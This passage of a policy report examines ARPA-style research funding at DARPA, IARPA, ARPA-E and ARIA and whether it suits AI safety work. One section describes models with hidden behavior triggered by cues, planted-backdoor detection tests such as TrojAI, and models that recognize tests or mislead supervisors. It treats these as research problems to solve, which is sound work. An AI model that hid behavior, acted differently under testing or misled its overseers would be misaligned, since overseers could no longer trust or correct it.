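# ARPA-Style Program Management and Its Use for AI Safety Research

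## What ARPA-style program management is

ARPA-style program management is a way of running public research in which one technical expert, on a contract of a few years, decides what a program should achieve, picks the teams that will attempt it, and redirects or stops their work as results come in. The name comes from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (now DARPA), which the US Department of Defense set up in 1958. Governments have copied the agency several times, and the copies relevant to this report are the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) for the US intelligence agencies, ARPA-E for energy, and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

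A program is a set of projects with one technical goal, a budget and an end date. The expert in charge is the program manager, called a program director at ARPA-E and a Programme Director at ARIA. The teams that do the research are called performers, or Creators at ARIA.

### Two ways to spend £20m

Suppose a government has £20m for research on storing electricity. The usual route is peer review. An agency invites proposals, and a few hundred researchers submit their own ideas. A panel of experts scores each one. The agency averages the scores, ranks the proposals and funds them from the top down until the money runs out, which might mean forty grants of £500,000. Each grant holder then spends three years on the proposed plan, or on a better idea found along the way, and reports at the end. By then the panel has dissolved, and nobody is responsible for checking whether the forty projects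 together have brought a cheap battery any closer.

An ARPA-style program starts with the person hired to run it. For example, the agency might hire an electrochemist from a battery company, who spends a year visiting laboratories, factories and grid operators. The electrochemist concludes that energy storage would spread by itself below a certain cost, and that a few neglected chemistries might reach that cost, which becomes the program's goal. The electrochemist then persuades a university group to work with a manufacturer, turns down some well-regarded proposals that don't serve the goal, gives eight teams £2m each, and keeps £4m in reserve. A year later, two teams have missed their targets, and the electrochemist moves their remaining money to the two teams that look closest to the goal.

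*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical ARPA-E program as spending $30m on ten teams. All four researchers had taken part in the National Academies' review of ARPA-E, so they know the agency well but are not quite outsiders. The paper also describes GRIDS, a 2010 ARPA-E storage program that accepted only ideas with a projected cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour. The battery industry has since adopted that figure as a benchmark.

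The argument for letting one person decide what to fund rests on a known weakness of panels. Nobody can predict research results well, so an agency asks several experts and averages their opinions, which favors proposals that nobody objects to. Azoulay and colleagues cite evidence that panels are biased against novelty, a serious problem for an agency meant to fund novel work. The drawback of relying on one program manager is that they can spend £20m on a pet idea that a panel could have outvoted.

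There is also evidence that good researchers do better when funders give them more freedom. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, chooses scientists instead of projects and lets them change direction. The scientists it funds publish more high-impact papers than similarly qualified scientists whose government grants commit them to aims fixed beforehand. An ARPA-style agency takes much of that freedom away from researchers. Azoulay and colleagues reply that the program manager does the exploring instead, by choosing a goal, picking the projects and tolerating some failures. If that is right, the model depends heavily on whom the agency hires as managers.

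### The four features

Azoulay and colleagues compared DARPA with ARPA-E and identified four features that the two share.

Outsiders notice organizational flexibility least. The agency stands apart from the rest of its department. ARPA-E's director, for instance, reports directly to the Secretary of Energy. The agency also has few layers of management. ARPA-E's program directors all report to one deputy director, and DARPA, with a budget about ten times larger, adds only technical offices between its program managers and the agency's leadership. Both agencies can hire outside civil service rules, which lets them hire faster and pay more. Both can also sign "other transactions", which are agreements for cases where a standard federal grant or contract does not fit, such as when a performer wants special terms on intellectual property. A DARPA manager can get millions of dollars to a team almost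 overnight.

In bottom-up program design, the person who will run the program chooses its goal. The agency's leaders can influence that choice, for example by hiring a geologist in the hope of a program on geothermal energy, but the geologist then works fairly freely until the leaders approve or reject the finished design. Managers look for "white space", meaning a real need that other funders neglect and where a limited sum could make a difference. They then usually set a numerical goal, as GRIDS did, so that they can hold each project to it later.

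Program managers also have discretion in choosing projects. DARPA managers can choose whom to fund without any outside review. ARPA-E, which is more exposed politically, collects reviews, but its program directors treat them as advice. Goldstein and Kearney, who had access to ARPA-E's internal records, compared the directors' choices with those that a simple ranking by average review score would have produced. In one program, more than half of the 22 winning projects scored too low to have been funded under the ranking. Across everything ARPA-E funded from 2009 to 2015, the share was about half. The directors also chose projects on which reviewers disagreed more, so they use their discretion to fund more uncertain projects. The comparison cannot show whether they chose better than the ranking would have.

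Program managers also have discretion over who is on the teams. For ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, program manager Robert Taylor passed over the large contractor Raytheon and gave the work to a group that included the firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman, because that group seemed a better cultural fit.

The fourth feature is active management, which researchers used to ordinary grants find strangest. Most public funders leave a project alone once they have funded it. An ARPA-style agency keeps the right to change a project's tasks, milestones, budget and length during the work, or to end it. Performers report every quarter. ARPA-E's directors have used these powers more generously than the model's reputation suggests, increasing budgets and project lengths more often than they reduced them. However, projects that missed a major milestone were far more likely to end early.

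Azoulay and colleagues conjecture that the four features work only as a set, though nobody had tested this when they wrote. A manager who deliberately picks controversial projects needs the power to stop the bad ones, and someone with the talent to do all this may not take a job with less authority. The conjecture matters to any funder that hopes to adopt only one of the features.

### A program manager's term

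DARPA often recruits program managers when its staff meet a promising researcher through their own work and suggest a stint at the agency. IARPA also advertises the job. Its parent organization, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), asks applicants for a two-page pitch for a new program, so IARPA judges the person and the idea together. The pitch must answer the Heilmeier questions, a short list named after a 1970s DARPA director that begins with "What are you trying to do?" Successful candidates leave a post at a university, a company or another part of government, and those joining IARPA also need a Top Secret clearance.

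The new director then designs the program, which can take up to 18 months at ARPA-E. The director talks to researchers and possible users, holds workshops and pitches the result to the agency's leaders, who either accept it or ask for more exploration. A director's contract at ARPA-E lasts 36 months, so most directors there create only one program.

Once the leaders agree, the manager invites proposals, chooses the teams and manages them. IARPA managers also write the test criteria and look after procurement and money, according to IARPA's *A Day in the Life of a PM*. Besides reporting, DARPA's teams present to each other every quarter, and ARPA-E's gather once a year. These meetings can have effects that outlast any single project, because they bring together people who would otherwise never have met.

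An ARPA-E program director on a single three-year contract leaves before the program's projects finish, because design takes 18 months and projects typically run for three years, or four and a half years in total. A successor then inherits teams and goals that somebody else chose. The problem is smaller at IARPA, where terms last three to five years, about the length of one of its programs.

Former managers tend to do well. Arati Prabhakar ran DARPA programs and later directed the agency. Jason Matheny rose from program manager to director of IARPA and, according to IARPA's *Our People*, now heads the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. Turnover brings in people with new ideas, but it also means that every few years the agency loses much of what a manager has learned.

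### From Sputnik to ARIA

The Soviet Union put Sputnik 1 into orbit in October 1957, and the United States created ARPA a few months later to prevent more surprises like it. ARPA oversaw the American space effort until NASA was operating, and in 1960 it turned to risky military technology that private firms would not support. Its directors in the 1960s hired strong engineers and scientists and gave them a lot of freedom. The Vietnam War brought pressure for results that soldiers could use, and in 1972 the agency became DARPA. It went back to the old name from 1993 to 1996.

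DARPA's management style has also shifted back and forth. In the 1960s and the 1990s, the agency mostly relied on choosing the right people. George Heilmeier, director from 1975 to 1977, and Tony Tether, director from 2001 to 2008, relied more on milestones and go/no-go decisions, scheduled points at which a project continues only if it has met a condition fixed in advance. Because of these shifts, anyone who recommends "the DARPA model" should specify which decade they mean.

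Historians credit DARPA with a part in creating the internet, the laser and the personal computer, and other departments copied it largely because of that reputation. The Department of Homeland Security started its version in 2002. IARPA followed in 2007 and absorbed a research office that the CIA had founded in 1998. Also in 2007, Congress authorized ARPA-E, after a National Academies committee had called for a DARPA for energy, and first funded it in 2009. The British Parliament passed the ARIA Act in 2022, and ARIA began work in 2023.

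### The four agencies in 2026

DARPA puts its budget for fiscal 2026 at $4.322bn, and the president has asked Congress for $5.039bn for 2027, about 17% more. Stephen Winchell, who had worked on AI and autonomy at a Pentagon office, became director in May 2025. A year later DARPA (2026) renamed two of its six technical offices. One of them, the Information Innovation Office, which covers computing, went back to its old name, the Information Processing Techniques Office.

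IARPA's position is much less settled because its parent agency, ODNI, has been shrinking fast. In August 2025 ODNI announced large staff cuts and a budget reduction of more than $700m a year (PBS). By July 2026 it had little more than half the staff it had in early 2025 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Later that month the acting intelligence chief announced a 30% staff reduction and said a fifth and "near final" round of dismissals was under way (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*). It is unclear how much of this fell on IARPA.

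IARPA has had a new director, Russell Miller, since December 2025, and its *Leadership* describes his task as leading a transition within "ODNI 2.0", the reorganization of its parent office. The agency is still starting programs, and in April 2026 it released five focused on AI under a framework that aims at faster delivery (IARPA, 2026). It has also opened a Solutions Marketplace, where companies can submit technology until July 2027. *How the IARPA Solutions Marketplace Will Change Acquisition* (Host, 2026) explains that government customers can browse submissions IARPA has already vetted and move toward a contract without starting a new procurement. This makes buying technology faster, but it is quite different from setting a hard goal and recruiting teams to reach it. IARPA seems to be moving closer to deployment and somewhat further from the kind of research the ARPA model exists for.

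ARPA-E had a budget of $460m in fiscal 2025, and the White House asked Congress to cut that to $200m for 2026. The agency continues to make awards, and in June 2026 it announced $72m for research on critical minerals and magnets, Executive Gov reported.

ARIA has left its start-up phase. According to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026), its spending rose from £30.7m to £152.3m in a year, and by March 2026 it had 86 staff and 15 approved programmes. It spent well under its £183.9m limit, which it regards as normal for an agency that shifts funding according to results. Kathleen Fisher, who had been a DARPA program manager and then head of its Information Innovation Office, became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026.

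| Agency | Parent body | Customer | Latest budget | Program managers | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | US Department of War (formerly Defense) | US military | $4.322bn (fiscal 2026) | about 100 (2018) | 3–5 years |
| IARPA | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | US intelligence agencies | classified | more than 100 in total since 2007 | 3–5 years |
| ARPA-E | US Department of Energy | no single buyer; energy companies and investors | $460m (fiscal 2025) | about 15 (2018) | 3 years |
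| ARIA | UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | no single buyer; industry, government or investors | £183.9m limit, £152.3m spent (2025–26) | at least 10 (2025–26) | about 3–5 years |

*Quantum Leaps*, in Trajectory Magazine, reports that IARPA's total is secret. The customer column probably matters most for what follows. DARPA and IARPA know who will use a result, while ARPA-E and ARIA have to find a user each time.

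### Alignment, and who pays for research on it

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. It is hard because developers do not write a modern model's behavior line by line. They train the model on examples and on scores for its answers, and it can learn to score well in ways that nobody wanted, or to behave well only in situations that resemble its training. AI safety research is broader and covers any work to prevent serious harm from AI, including alignment, testing models for dangerous abilities, and security against misuse. Much of the money comes from frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Their alignment teams have the best access to those models, but they work for the companies whose products they study. Governments pay through institutes such as the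 UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models, funds outside researchers and signed a collaboration agreement with ARIA in July 2025. Philanthropists support universities and nonprofits. The best known is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. ARPA-style agencies entered the field late, and their largest programme so far is ARIA's £59m Safeguarded AI.

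## Deciding whether an AI safety problem suits an ARPA-style program

Azoulay and colleagues consider a problem "ARPA-able", or suited to the ARPA model, if the research serves a mission with measurable goals, the technology is young and has a lot of room to improve, and something in the field stops people from pursuing or using good ideas. These conditions come from experience with defense and energy, so they need some adapting for AI.

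### The three conditions

A mission lets the program manager start with a technology that somebody needs and work backwards to the research that would have to succeed for it to exist. Research with no practical goal, such as high-energy physics, offers no such starting point. A practical purpose isn't enough, though, because the manager also has to know which teams are ahead. Azoulay and colleagues give the BRAIN Initiative, an American neuroscience program, as an example of a poor fit. Its goal is to revolutionize the understanding of the human brain, but nobody can measure how much of the brain scientists understand, so a manager would struggle to make a go/no-go decision or defend choosing one team over another.

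The economist David Mowery has argued that DARPA also owed its success to having a single customer, the US military. Azoulay and colleagues think DARPA's clear mission mattered more, because the agency still influences how computing develops even though the military now buys only a small fraction of the world's computers. If they are right, the lack of an obvious government buyer does not rule out an ARPA-style program for AI safety.

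The condition about young technology comes from a pattern called the S-curve. A lot of effort brings small gains when a technology is new, then gains come quickly for a while, and later they shrink as the technology nears its limits. The ARPA model works best near the start of the curve, where the technology exists but few people have explored it. That excludes refining mature products and pursuing ideas that nobody has yet made work. There is some evidence for this middle position. Goldstein and Narayanamurti found in 2018 that ARPA-E's awards led to patents more often than similar awards from the rest of the Department of Energy, and to papers at least as often.

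The remaining condition is a market failure. Companies spend too little on research when others would get most of the benefit, and in some industries even a finished invention has trouble reaching customers. A new battery, for example, needs a lot of capital and has to compete with established suppliers as soon as it goes on sale. Public money adds less for new drugs, which have an easier path because a start-up can take one through early trials and then sell itself to a larger firm.

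AI labs pay for research that makes models follow instructions because users want models that do. They have much weaker reasons to pay for research on rare, severe failures that no customer has seen, or to publish a test that would help their rivals. A program manager should therefore ask whether a lab would fund the work without the program, and whether it would share the result.

### Four problems against the conditions

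Formal verification uses computer-checked mathematical proofs to show that software meets its written specification. It matters for AI safety because capable models can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs hospitals, power grids and AI labs. A manager can easily measure progress by tracking the number of lines proved, the cost per line, and how long a team of hackers needs to break in. The technology also works. In 2009 an Australian group finished verifying seL4, an operating system core of fewer than 10,000 lines of code, after about 20 person-years of work. DARPA used seL4 in HACMS, a program that Kathleen Fisher created before she moved to ARIA. In 2015 hackers with six weeks and access to part of the on-board system failed to take over an unmanned helicopter running HACMS software.

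Verification may no longer be neglected, because AI models have become good at writing proofs and companies are investing in that skill. But a proof shows only that software matches its specification, and somebody still has to write a specification that captures what people need. A new program should probably spend most of its money on writing such specifications.

A model with hidden behavior acts normally in tests but differently when a cue appears, such as a date or a phrase. An attacker may have planted the behavior by tampering with the training data, or the model may have picked it up in ordinary training. It is easy to build a program around planted behavior, as IARPA did with TrojAI. One team plants the behavior, other teams look for it, and the manager counts hits and false alarms. Detection methods exist but are immature. Labs do some of this research, but nobody has a strong commercial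 reason to build a detector that a regulator could use on any company's model.

The main doubt is whether a detector that finds planted behavior would also find behavior that nobody planted. Researchers usually plant a behavior in a short extra round of training, which may leave clearer traces than behavior that developed over months. Every team could hit its targets and still miss unplanted behavior, which is the more worrying case. A manager can reduce this risk by planting behavior in many ways and keeping some of the methods secret until the final test, but some doubt will remain.

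Supervising a system that outperforms you means judging work you could not have done yourself. Researchers study this by asking non-experts to judge a model's answers with AI help, on questions that experts can answer, and comparing their judgments with the experts'. Suppose non-experts judge 60% of answers correctly on their own and 81% with AI help, while experts judge 90% correctly. The AI help has then closed 70% of the gap between non-experts and experts, which is a measure a program manager can use.

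The metric can be calculated only when experts can grade the answers, but supervision matters most for work that no expert can check. Labs also have a commercial reason to fund this research, because better supervision improves training. A program could add more by focusing on cases where the model tries to mislead its supervisor.

Researchers in the theory of agency study what makes a system an agent, what it means for a system to have a goal, and whether an agent that can modify itself would keep its goals. They argue that nobody can be confident of aligning an agent without answering these questions. An ARPA-style program in this field would have the same problem as the BRAIN Initiative. A manager could measure progress by counting theorems, but teams would then choose easy ones to prove.

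Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* offers a counterargument. Resolution, a nonprofit alignment laboratory, holds that frontier models can now make real progress on theory, and that theory gives researchers more sources of ground truth than chasing scores on experimental tests. This is a good reason to put more money into theory but a weaker reason to run an ARPA-style program, because a proof checker can confirm only that a theorem follows from its definitions, not that the definitions describe real AI systems.

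| Problem | Measurable goal | Young technology that works | Neglected | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified software | Yes | Yes | Partly: companies invest in AI that writes proofs, less in specifications | Good fit |
| Detecting hidden behavior | Yes for planted behavior, unclear otherwise | Yes, at an early stage | Yes, for methods that outsiders can use | Good fit, if the tests are varied |
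| Supervising systems that outperform their supervisors | Only while experts can check the answers | Yes, at an early stage | Partly: labs fund what improves their products | Partial fit |
| Theory of agency | No | No | Yes | Poor fit |

### Access to the best models

Outside researchers can usually send questions to a frontier lab's model through a paid service. But research on hidden behavior often requires the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds, and labs rarely share them.

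Some companies publish the weights of their models, and these open-weight models are not far behind closed frontier models. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that on hacking tasks the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. It may differ for other abilities. Some funding is also available for research on open models. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers safety researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for the company's model-training service.

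Researchers can study many questions using a model six months behind the most advanced ones, but testing whether a particular company's model has a hidden behavior requires access to that model. The program then needs an agreement with the company, and the terms on publication matter as much as the access.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows why. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to study how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say what kind of evidence was missing.

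Terms like these would do more damage to an ARPA-style program, because its teams learn from each other's results and its manager has to justify ending a project. The manager should ask labs for written terms before inviting proposals and cut any part of the program that depends on access no lab will grant. Placing the testing inside AISI might also help, since its staff have priority access to top models.

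### A technology that moves during the program

METR also tracks how quickly AI is improving. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

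A three-year program spans ten doublings, a factor of about a thousand (2¹⁰ = 1,024). If the trend held, a program that began with models capable of 27-hour tasks would end with models capable of tasks that take a person about 14 years of full-time work. An ARPA-E program director's design phase can extend the period to 54 months, or fifteen doublings, a factor of about 33,000.

Those figures are too uncertain to plan on exactly, because the tasks are mostly software, success half the time is a low standard, and the trend could slow. But even if horizons doubled only every seven months, they would grow about 35-fold in three years.

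Growth like this soon makes a goal that names a fixed level of ability obsolete. A team that sets out to supervise models on one-day tasks may find after a year that the strongest models work on much longer ones. A goal defined relative to the frontier is safer, for example one that requires a method to close 70% of the gap between non-experts and experts for whichever model is strongest at the time of the test. The manager should also keep the phases short and hold back some of the budget. ARIA has already revised its AI programmes, including Safeguarded AI, to keep up.

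Better models make some safety problems easier and others harder. Verified software should get cheaper to produce each year because models can write proofs. Supervision gets harder as models pull further ahead of the people checking them. Detecting hidden behavior could become easier or harder, because AI can help with the search but a more capable model may also be better at recognizing a test. A manager who wants a success will prefer a problem that AI progress makes easier, but the problems it makes harder may need public money more.

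### Strategic Computing, 1983 to 1993

DARPA has tried to reach machine intelligence with a program before. The fullest account is Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA commissioned the history and promised access to its files, but never gave them complete access and later withdrew the funding. Former employees had kept better documents at home than the agency supplied.

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, imagined the Strategic Computing Initiative as a pyramid, with shared tools for researchers at the base, then better chips, computers with many processors working in parallel, AI software, and machine intelligence at the top. Advances in each layer would support the one above. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, added military products with deadlines because he needed something he could sell to Congress. The main three were a self-driving vehicle, an assistant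 for fighter pilots, and software to help naval commanders plan battles. The computers were to run ten billion instructions a second, and to see, hear and speak. Congress, worried about Japan's ambitious new AI program, funded the initiative.

By its own accounts DARPA spent $1,000,417,775.68. The results were mixed:

- Computer vision and expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, were the biggest disappointments.
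- DARPA canceled the vehicle and the pilot's assistant, though some parts of the assistant proved useful.
- The Navy received two planning systems that it went on to use. People involved credited DART, a logistics program, with doing enough in the 1991 Gulf War to repay everything DARPA had spent on AI during the initiative.
- Speech recognition met or exceeded the goals of 1983.
- Parallel computers reached paying customers, although they were very hard to program for most purposes.

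By the early 1990s, DARPA had let the goal of machine intelligence drop and was pursuing faster computers instead.

Roland and Shiman conclude that the initiative "failed for want of connection". The layers of the pyramid had to work together, but several depended on things nobody had yet invented. They argue that a manager can plan a spacecraft from parts in hand or within reach, but cannot schedule inventions in the same way. Management was also unstable. They count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme, none of which lasted long. Kahn, Cooper and Lynn Conway, whom DARPA had hired to carry out the plan, all left within months of each other in 1985. Budget cuts followed in 1986 and 1987.

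This counts only partly against the ARPA model, because the initiative did not meet the conditions that Azoulay and colleagues later described. Nobody had a measure of machine intelligence, and the top layers of the pyramid relied on technology that did not exist yet. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of the book, suggests that it was too early for many of the goals. The initiative also tried to advance a whole field from one office, which is a much bigger job than running one program with one goal.

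The speech work looked more like a normal ARPA program. Charles Wayne, who managed it from 1988, gave every team the same recorded speech to test its system on, and the teams compared results at annual meetings that Wayne's office director called "bake-offs". By the fall of 1989, one system could recognize a thousand-word vocabulary from any speaker with 94% accuracy, at close to normal speed. This supports the ARPA model, although speech may have been an easier problem than vision.

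The way the initiative ended does count against the model. DARPA could drop a failing goal without explaining the failure, and Congress never asked for an explanation. Roland and Shiman want Congress to require a review after any project this large. They also suggest that DARPA may fail in 85% of its attempts. If so, a single failure is weak evidence about the method, and honest reporting of failures is more important.

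A program to build safe superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) out of parts that nobody has invented would repeat the 1983 plan. A program to develop one of those parts, with a test that works today, has better prospects.

### What DARPA and IARPA have been funding

The American agencies now mostly choose narrower targets. Besides the five AI programs that IARPA released in April 2026, their work on the reliability and security of AI in 2025 and 2026 has included:

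- **AIQ** (DARPA), which develops mathematics for predicting when an AI system will work and when it will fail.
- **SABER** (DARPA), which attacks military AI systems in order to find their weaknesses before an enemy does.
- **ANSR** (DARPA), which combines neural networks with logical reasoning so that engineers can produce evidence that an autonomous system is safe.
- **PROVERS** (DARPA), which aims to make formal verification usable by engineers who are not specialists in it.
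- **In the Moment** (DARPA), which studies whether people will trust an algorithm with hard decisions, such as whom to treat first on a battlefield, if its priorities match their own.
- **TrojAI** (IARPA), on planted behavior in models.
- **BENGAL** (IARPA), which looks at the weaknesses of large language models, such as bias and misleading output, that could harm intelligence analysis.

Most of these programs concern systems that soldiers or analysts might use soon. Several would help with alignment, but none addresses how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors.

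### When another kind of funding is better

Azoulay and colleagues sort research funding by where the ideas come from and who controls the work. An ARPA-style agency supplies the ideas and controls the work. Other funders set the problem and then let researchers run the work, or let researchers choose the problem as well.

The largest example of open grants for alignment is AISI's Alignment Project, which funds research on a stated problem but lets applicants choose the approach. It launched in July 2025 with over £15m, and by February 2026 new partners had brought the total to £27m, including £5.6m from OpenAI. ARIA also funds it. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation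 board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 won funding, about one in thirteen of the original applications.

Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1m, and recipients can get computing power and advice from AISI's researchers. The winners include economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could shape an AI system's behavior, and a Stanford team that wants to make the results of training more predictable.

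Open grants are the better choice when nobody knows which approach will work or how to measure progress, so they suit the theory of agency. They also bring in people from other fields whom a program manager might not have considered. As is usual with peer-reviewed grants, nobody is responsible for combining the Alignment Project's 60 projects. Funding can also be irregular. In February AISI expected to open another round in the summer, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes applications as closed and a similar program in 2026 as unlikely. AISI does expect to run other academic grants.

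A focused research organization is a nonprofit that employs a full-time team, usually for about five years, to build one tool or dataset that many researchers need. The work is too large for a university group and not profitable enough for a company. One such organization develops Lean, a programming language for writing computer-checkable proofs, used in mathematics and software verification. A focused research organization works better than an ARPA-style program when the need is clear, one design will do, and the work is mostly engineering. If several rival approaches are worth trying, a program manager can fund them all and then stop funding the weaker ones, which a single organization would find hard to do with its own staff.

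Resolution is the closest thing to this in alignment, although it has a broad research agenda and no announced end date. It began in June 2026 and a month later had a $160m commitment from Coefficient Giving, roughly twice the budget of Safeguarded AI. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reported that Coefficient Giving's chief executive called it the funder's biggest grant for technical AI safety. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation, far less time than an ARPA-E director may spend on design. Resolution will receive $108m, plus up to $52m depending on its hiring and computing needs. An ARPA-style manager would have tied at least some of the $52m to research results.

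Work inside frontier labs is best when a method needs the newest model or a large training run, which outside teams cannot easily get. Resolution, for example, plans no large training runs. Lab researchers can also try an idea on a model that the company is about to release and see within weeks whether it helps. But the company decides what to study and what to publish. A public program is more useful for comparing methods from several labs on the same test, or when the finding might be bad news for the company whose model was studied.

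## Hiring the program manager and setting authority, term and safeguards

An ARPA-style agency hires the manager before it has a program, because designing the program is the manager's first task. If it hires the wrong person, it may lose a year or more before anyone notices. It also has to settle in advance how much the manager can decide alone, how long they can stay, and which jobs they can take afterwards.

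### What the job requires

Joshua Elliott, a DARPA program manager from 2017 to 2023, says in Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs* that the agency has traditionally looked for people with ambitious ideas and a lot of drive who can explain themselves well. It gave little weight to management experience, partly because it often hires academics, who rarely have any. Elliott, a particle physicist by training, regrets taking so long to learn how to manage.

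Coordinating people is a large part of the job. Elliott's program ASIST set out to build AI that could understand a small human team well enough to coach it. It needed computer scientists to build the AI, psychologists to study the teams, and another group to build the virtual game in which the program tested both. Program meetings at DARPA can bring together as many as 200 people every six months, with working-group calls most days in between. Elliott also took on too much. He says things start to slip when one person has eight programs and fourteen handovers to users. According to Sifted, Kathleen Fisher's old office at DARPA had about 20 managers for more than 50 programs, or roughly two and a half each.

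Elliott distinguishes managers who inspire a field with a new idea from managers who can push a half-finished technology until somebody uses it. He suspects that some programs suit one kind more than the other, but doesn't think either is better. Verified software already works and mostly needs to become cheaper and easier to use, so a program on it probably needs the second kind. Supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors is at an earlier stage, and a manager with a new idea might do more for it.

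A manager must also be willing to drop their own idea. Over four years Elliott spent $10m to $12m on software that extracted cause-and-effect relationships from text for analysts. When large language models arrived, he replaced most of it with one, which did as well or better on the first attempt. Anyone running an AI safety program should expect this to happen, perhaps more than once. Even if an applicant's method looks good at the interview, they may find it hard to abandon if their reputation rests on it alone.

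ARIA tries to select for this. Its founding chief executive, Ilan Gur, told MPs in September 2025 that its criteria include technical depth, an adaptable mind and independence of thought (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency*, 2025). ARIA told its second group of directors that they had to develop at least one other idea before pursuing the one they arrived with. Jenny Read, a vision scientist in the first group, planned to apply vision science to robotics. After talking to researchers, she decided that robotics needed better hardware and built her program around that.

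### Managers as builders of networks

Erica Fuchs, who wrote *Funding Breakthrough Research* with three other researchers, had earlier studied how DARPA managers influence a field. Her *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development* (2010) is a case study of the DARPA office that funds microelectronics from 1992 to 2008, based largely on interviews.

Fuchs found that managers worked in much the same way throughout, even after Tony Tether became director in 2001 and shifted money toward established companies and nearer-term goals. They looked for new directions by bringing leading researchers together, then funded people in separate places who were working on related problems and made them share early results with each other. DARPA's support also served as an endorsement, which helped researchers win money from companies and other agencies. The managers left it to others to keep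 the technology going. Fuchs concludes that they picked winners less than people assume and influenced research mainly by changing who worked with whom.

The study covers one office in a field with a large industry ready to take over the results, and interviews cannot show how quickly chips would have improved without DARPA. Still, ARIA has a similar example. A British nonprofit that uses ultrasound to alter brain activity met a National Health Service neurosurgeon through a list that ARIA keeps for applicants seeking partners. The surgeon treats people whose depression does not respond to drugs, and ARIA now funds their joint clinical trial.

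If Fuchs is right, an agency should ask whether a candidate can bring together people who would not otherwise meet, as well as whether they are a good researcher. Several of the useful connections in alignment are between fields. Gur told MPs that Safeguarded AI began with the observation that few people worked on both AI and the mathematics of verification. A candidate known only to other alignment researchers would find it hard to make a connection like that.

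### Recruiting outside the civil service

DARPA has several ways to hire people outside the ordinary civil-service rules. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university can lend a professor to a federal agency for two years, with a possible two more. The professor keeps the university job, and the agency usually reimburses the salary. Congress has also allowed DARPA to appoint a limited number of scientists and engineers directly, for four years with a possible two more, and to pay them more than the standard scale allows.

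Joshua Elliott was about to take leave from the University of Chicago to run a start-up when a program manager he had met once phoned to suggest an interview. The main part of the interview was a practice pitch for a program. Elliott estimates that nine times out of ten, a new manager ends up running a modified version of the pitch or something else. He pitched AI for scientific modeling, but launched ASIST first and a large program on his original idea later. An agency should therefore judge a pitch mainly on how the candidate reasons, perhaps by giving them evidence against their idea and seeing how they respond.

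ARIA recruits its directors in groups through open competition, roughly every other year. About three-quarters of the first group had mainly academic backgrounds, so ARIA sought people from industry and start-ups for the second. According to ARIA, applications for the third group, which starts in May 2027, closed on September 28, 2026.

DARPA often hires through personal contacts, which tends to produce people the staff already know. In AI safety, that could mean hiring repeatedly from the same few organizations. An open competition reaches more people but takes longer. A director who applied to ARIA on the closing date would start about seven months later. In that time, AI time horizons would double almost twice at METR's estimated rate. ARIA's chair at the time, Matt Clifford, told MPs that long notice periods had slowed the agency more than anything else. For a fast-moving subject, it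 would make sense to hold an open competition but let successful candidates start as soon as they are free.

### Who signs off a program

After DARPA's leaders approve a program and its budget, the program manager chooses among the proposals, and the leaders of the manager's technical office must approve the choices. The manager then has wide freedom, with a program review about once a year.

At ARIA, the chief executive approves both the program and the main funding decisions. Gur told MPs that he expected six or seven programs to come up for approval in the next six months and that at least one would not be good enough yet. The board discusses how much risk the agency should take and supervises its finances, where Clifford said there was no appetite for risk, but it stays out of individual programs. Gur argued that ARIA could work this way because it was small. If its 16 directors and the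 chief executive sat around a table, somebody would know why ARIA had made any given decision, and Gur could defend it. That argument would be weaker if ARIA grew much larger.

Allison Gardner, a Labour MP, asked whether anyone outside ARIA could stop a program on ethical grounds. Nobody on its advisory bodies can. The hardest test of this arrangement so far is Exploring Climate Cooling, a program that funds research on ways to cool the planet and has drawn public protest. ARIA set up a committee of international experts that can see all the information about the projects. The committee reviewed the proposals ARIA intended to fund and advised Gur. It has no veto, but its members can publish their concerns at any time without permission.

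Gur objects to a veto because a committee responsible for the final decision would grow cautious and approve only what everyone could accept, a weakness that critics also find in peer review. The right to go public is an easy way to keep a check on the manager without making the committee so cautious. It would work less well for some AI safety research. If a program found a reliable way to plant hidden behavior in commercial models, and a committee member thought the manager was handling the method carelessly, publishing the concern might spread the method. A program of this kind also needs a private route, such as a right for the committee to take its concern directly to the board and receive a written answer.

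### Three years, or perhaps five

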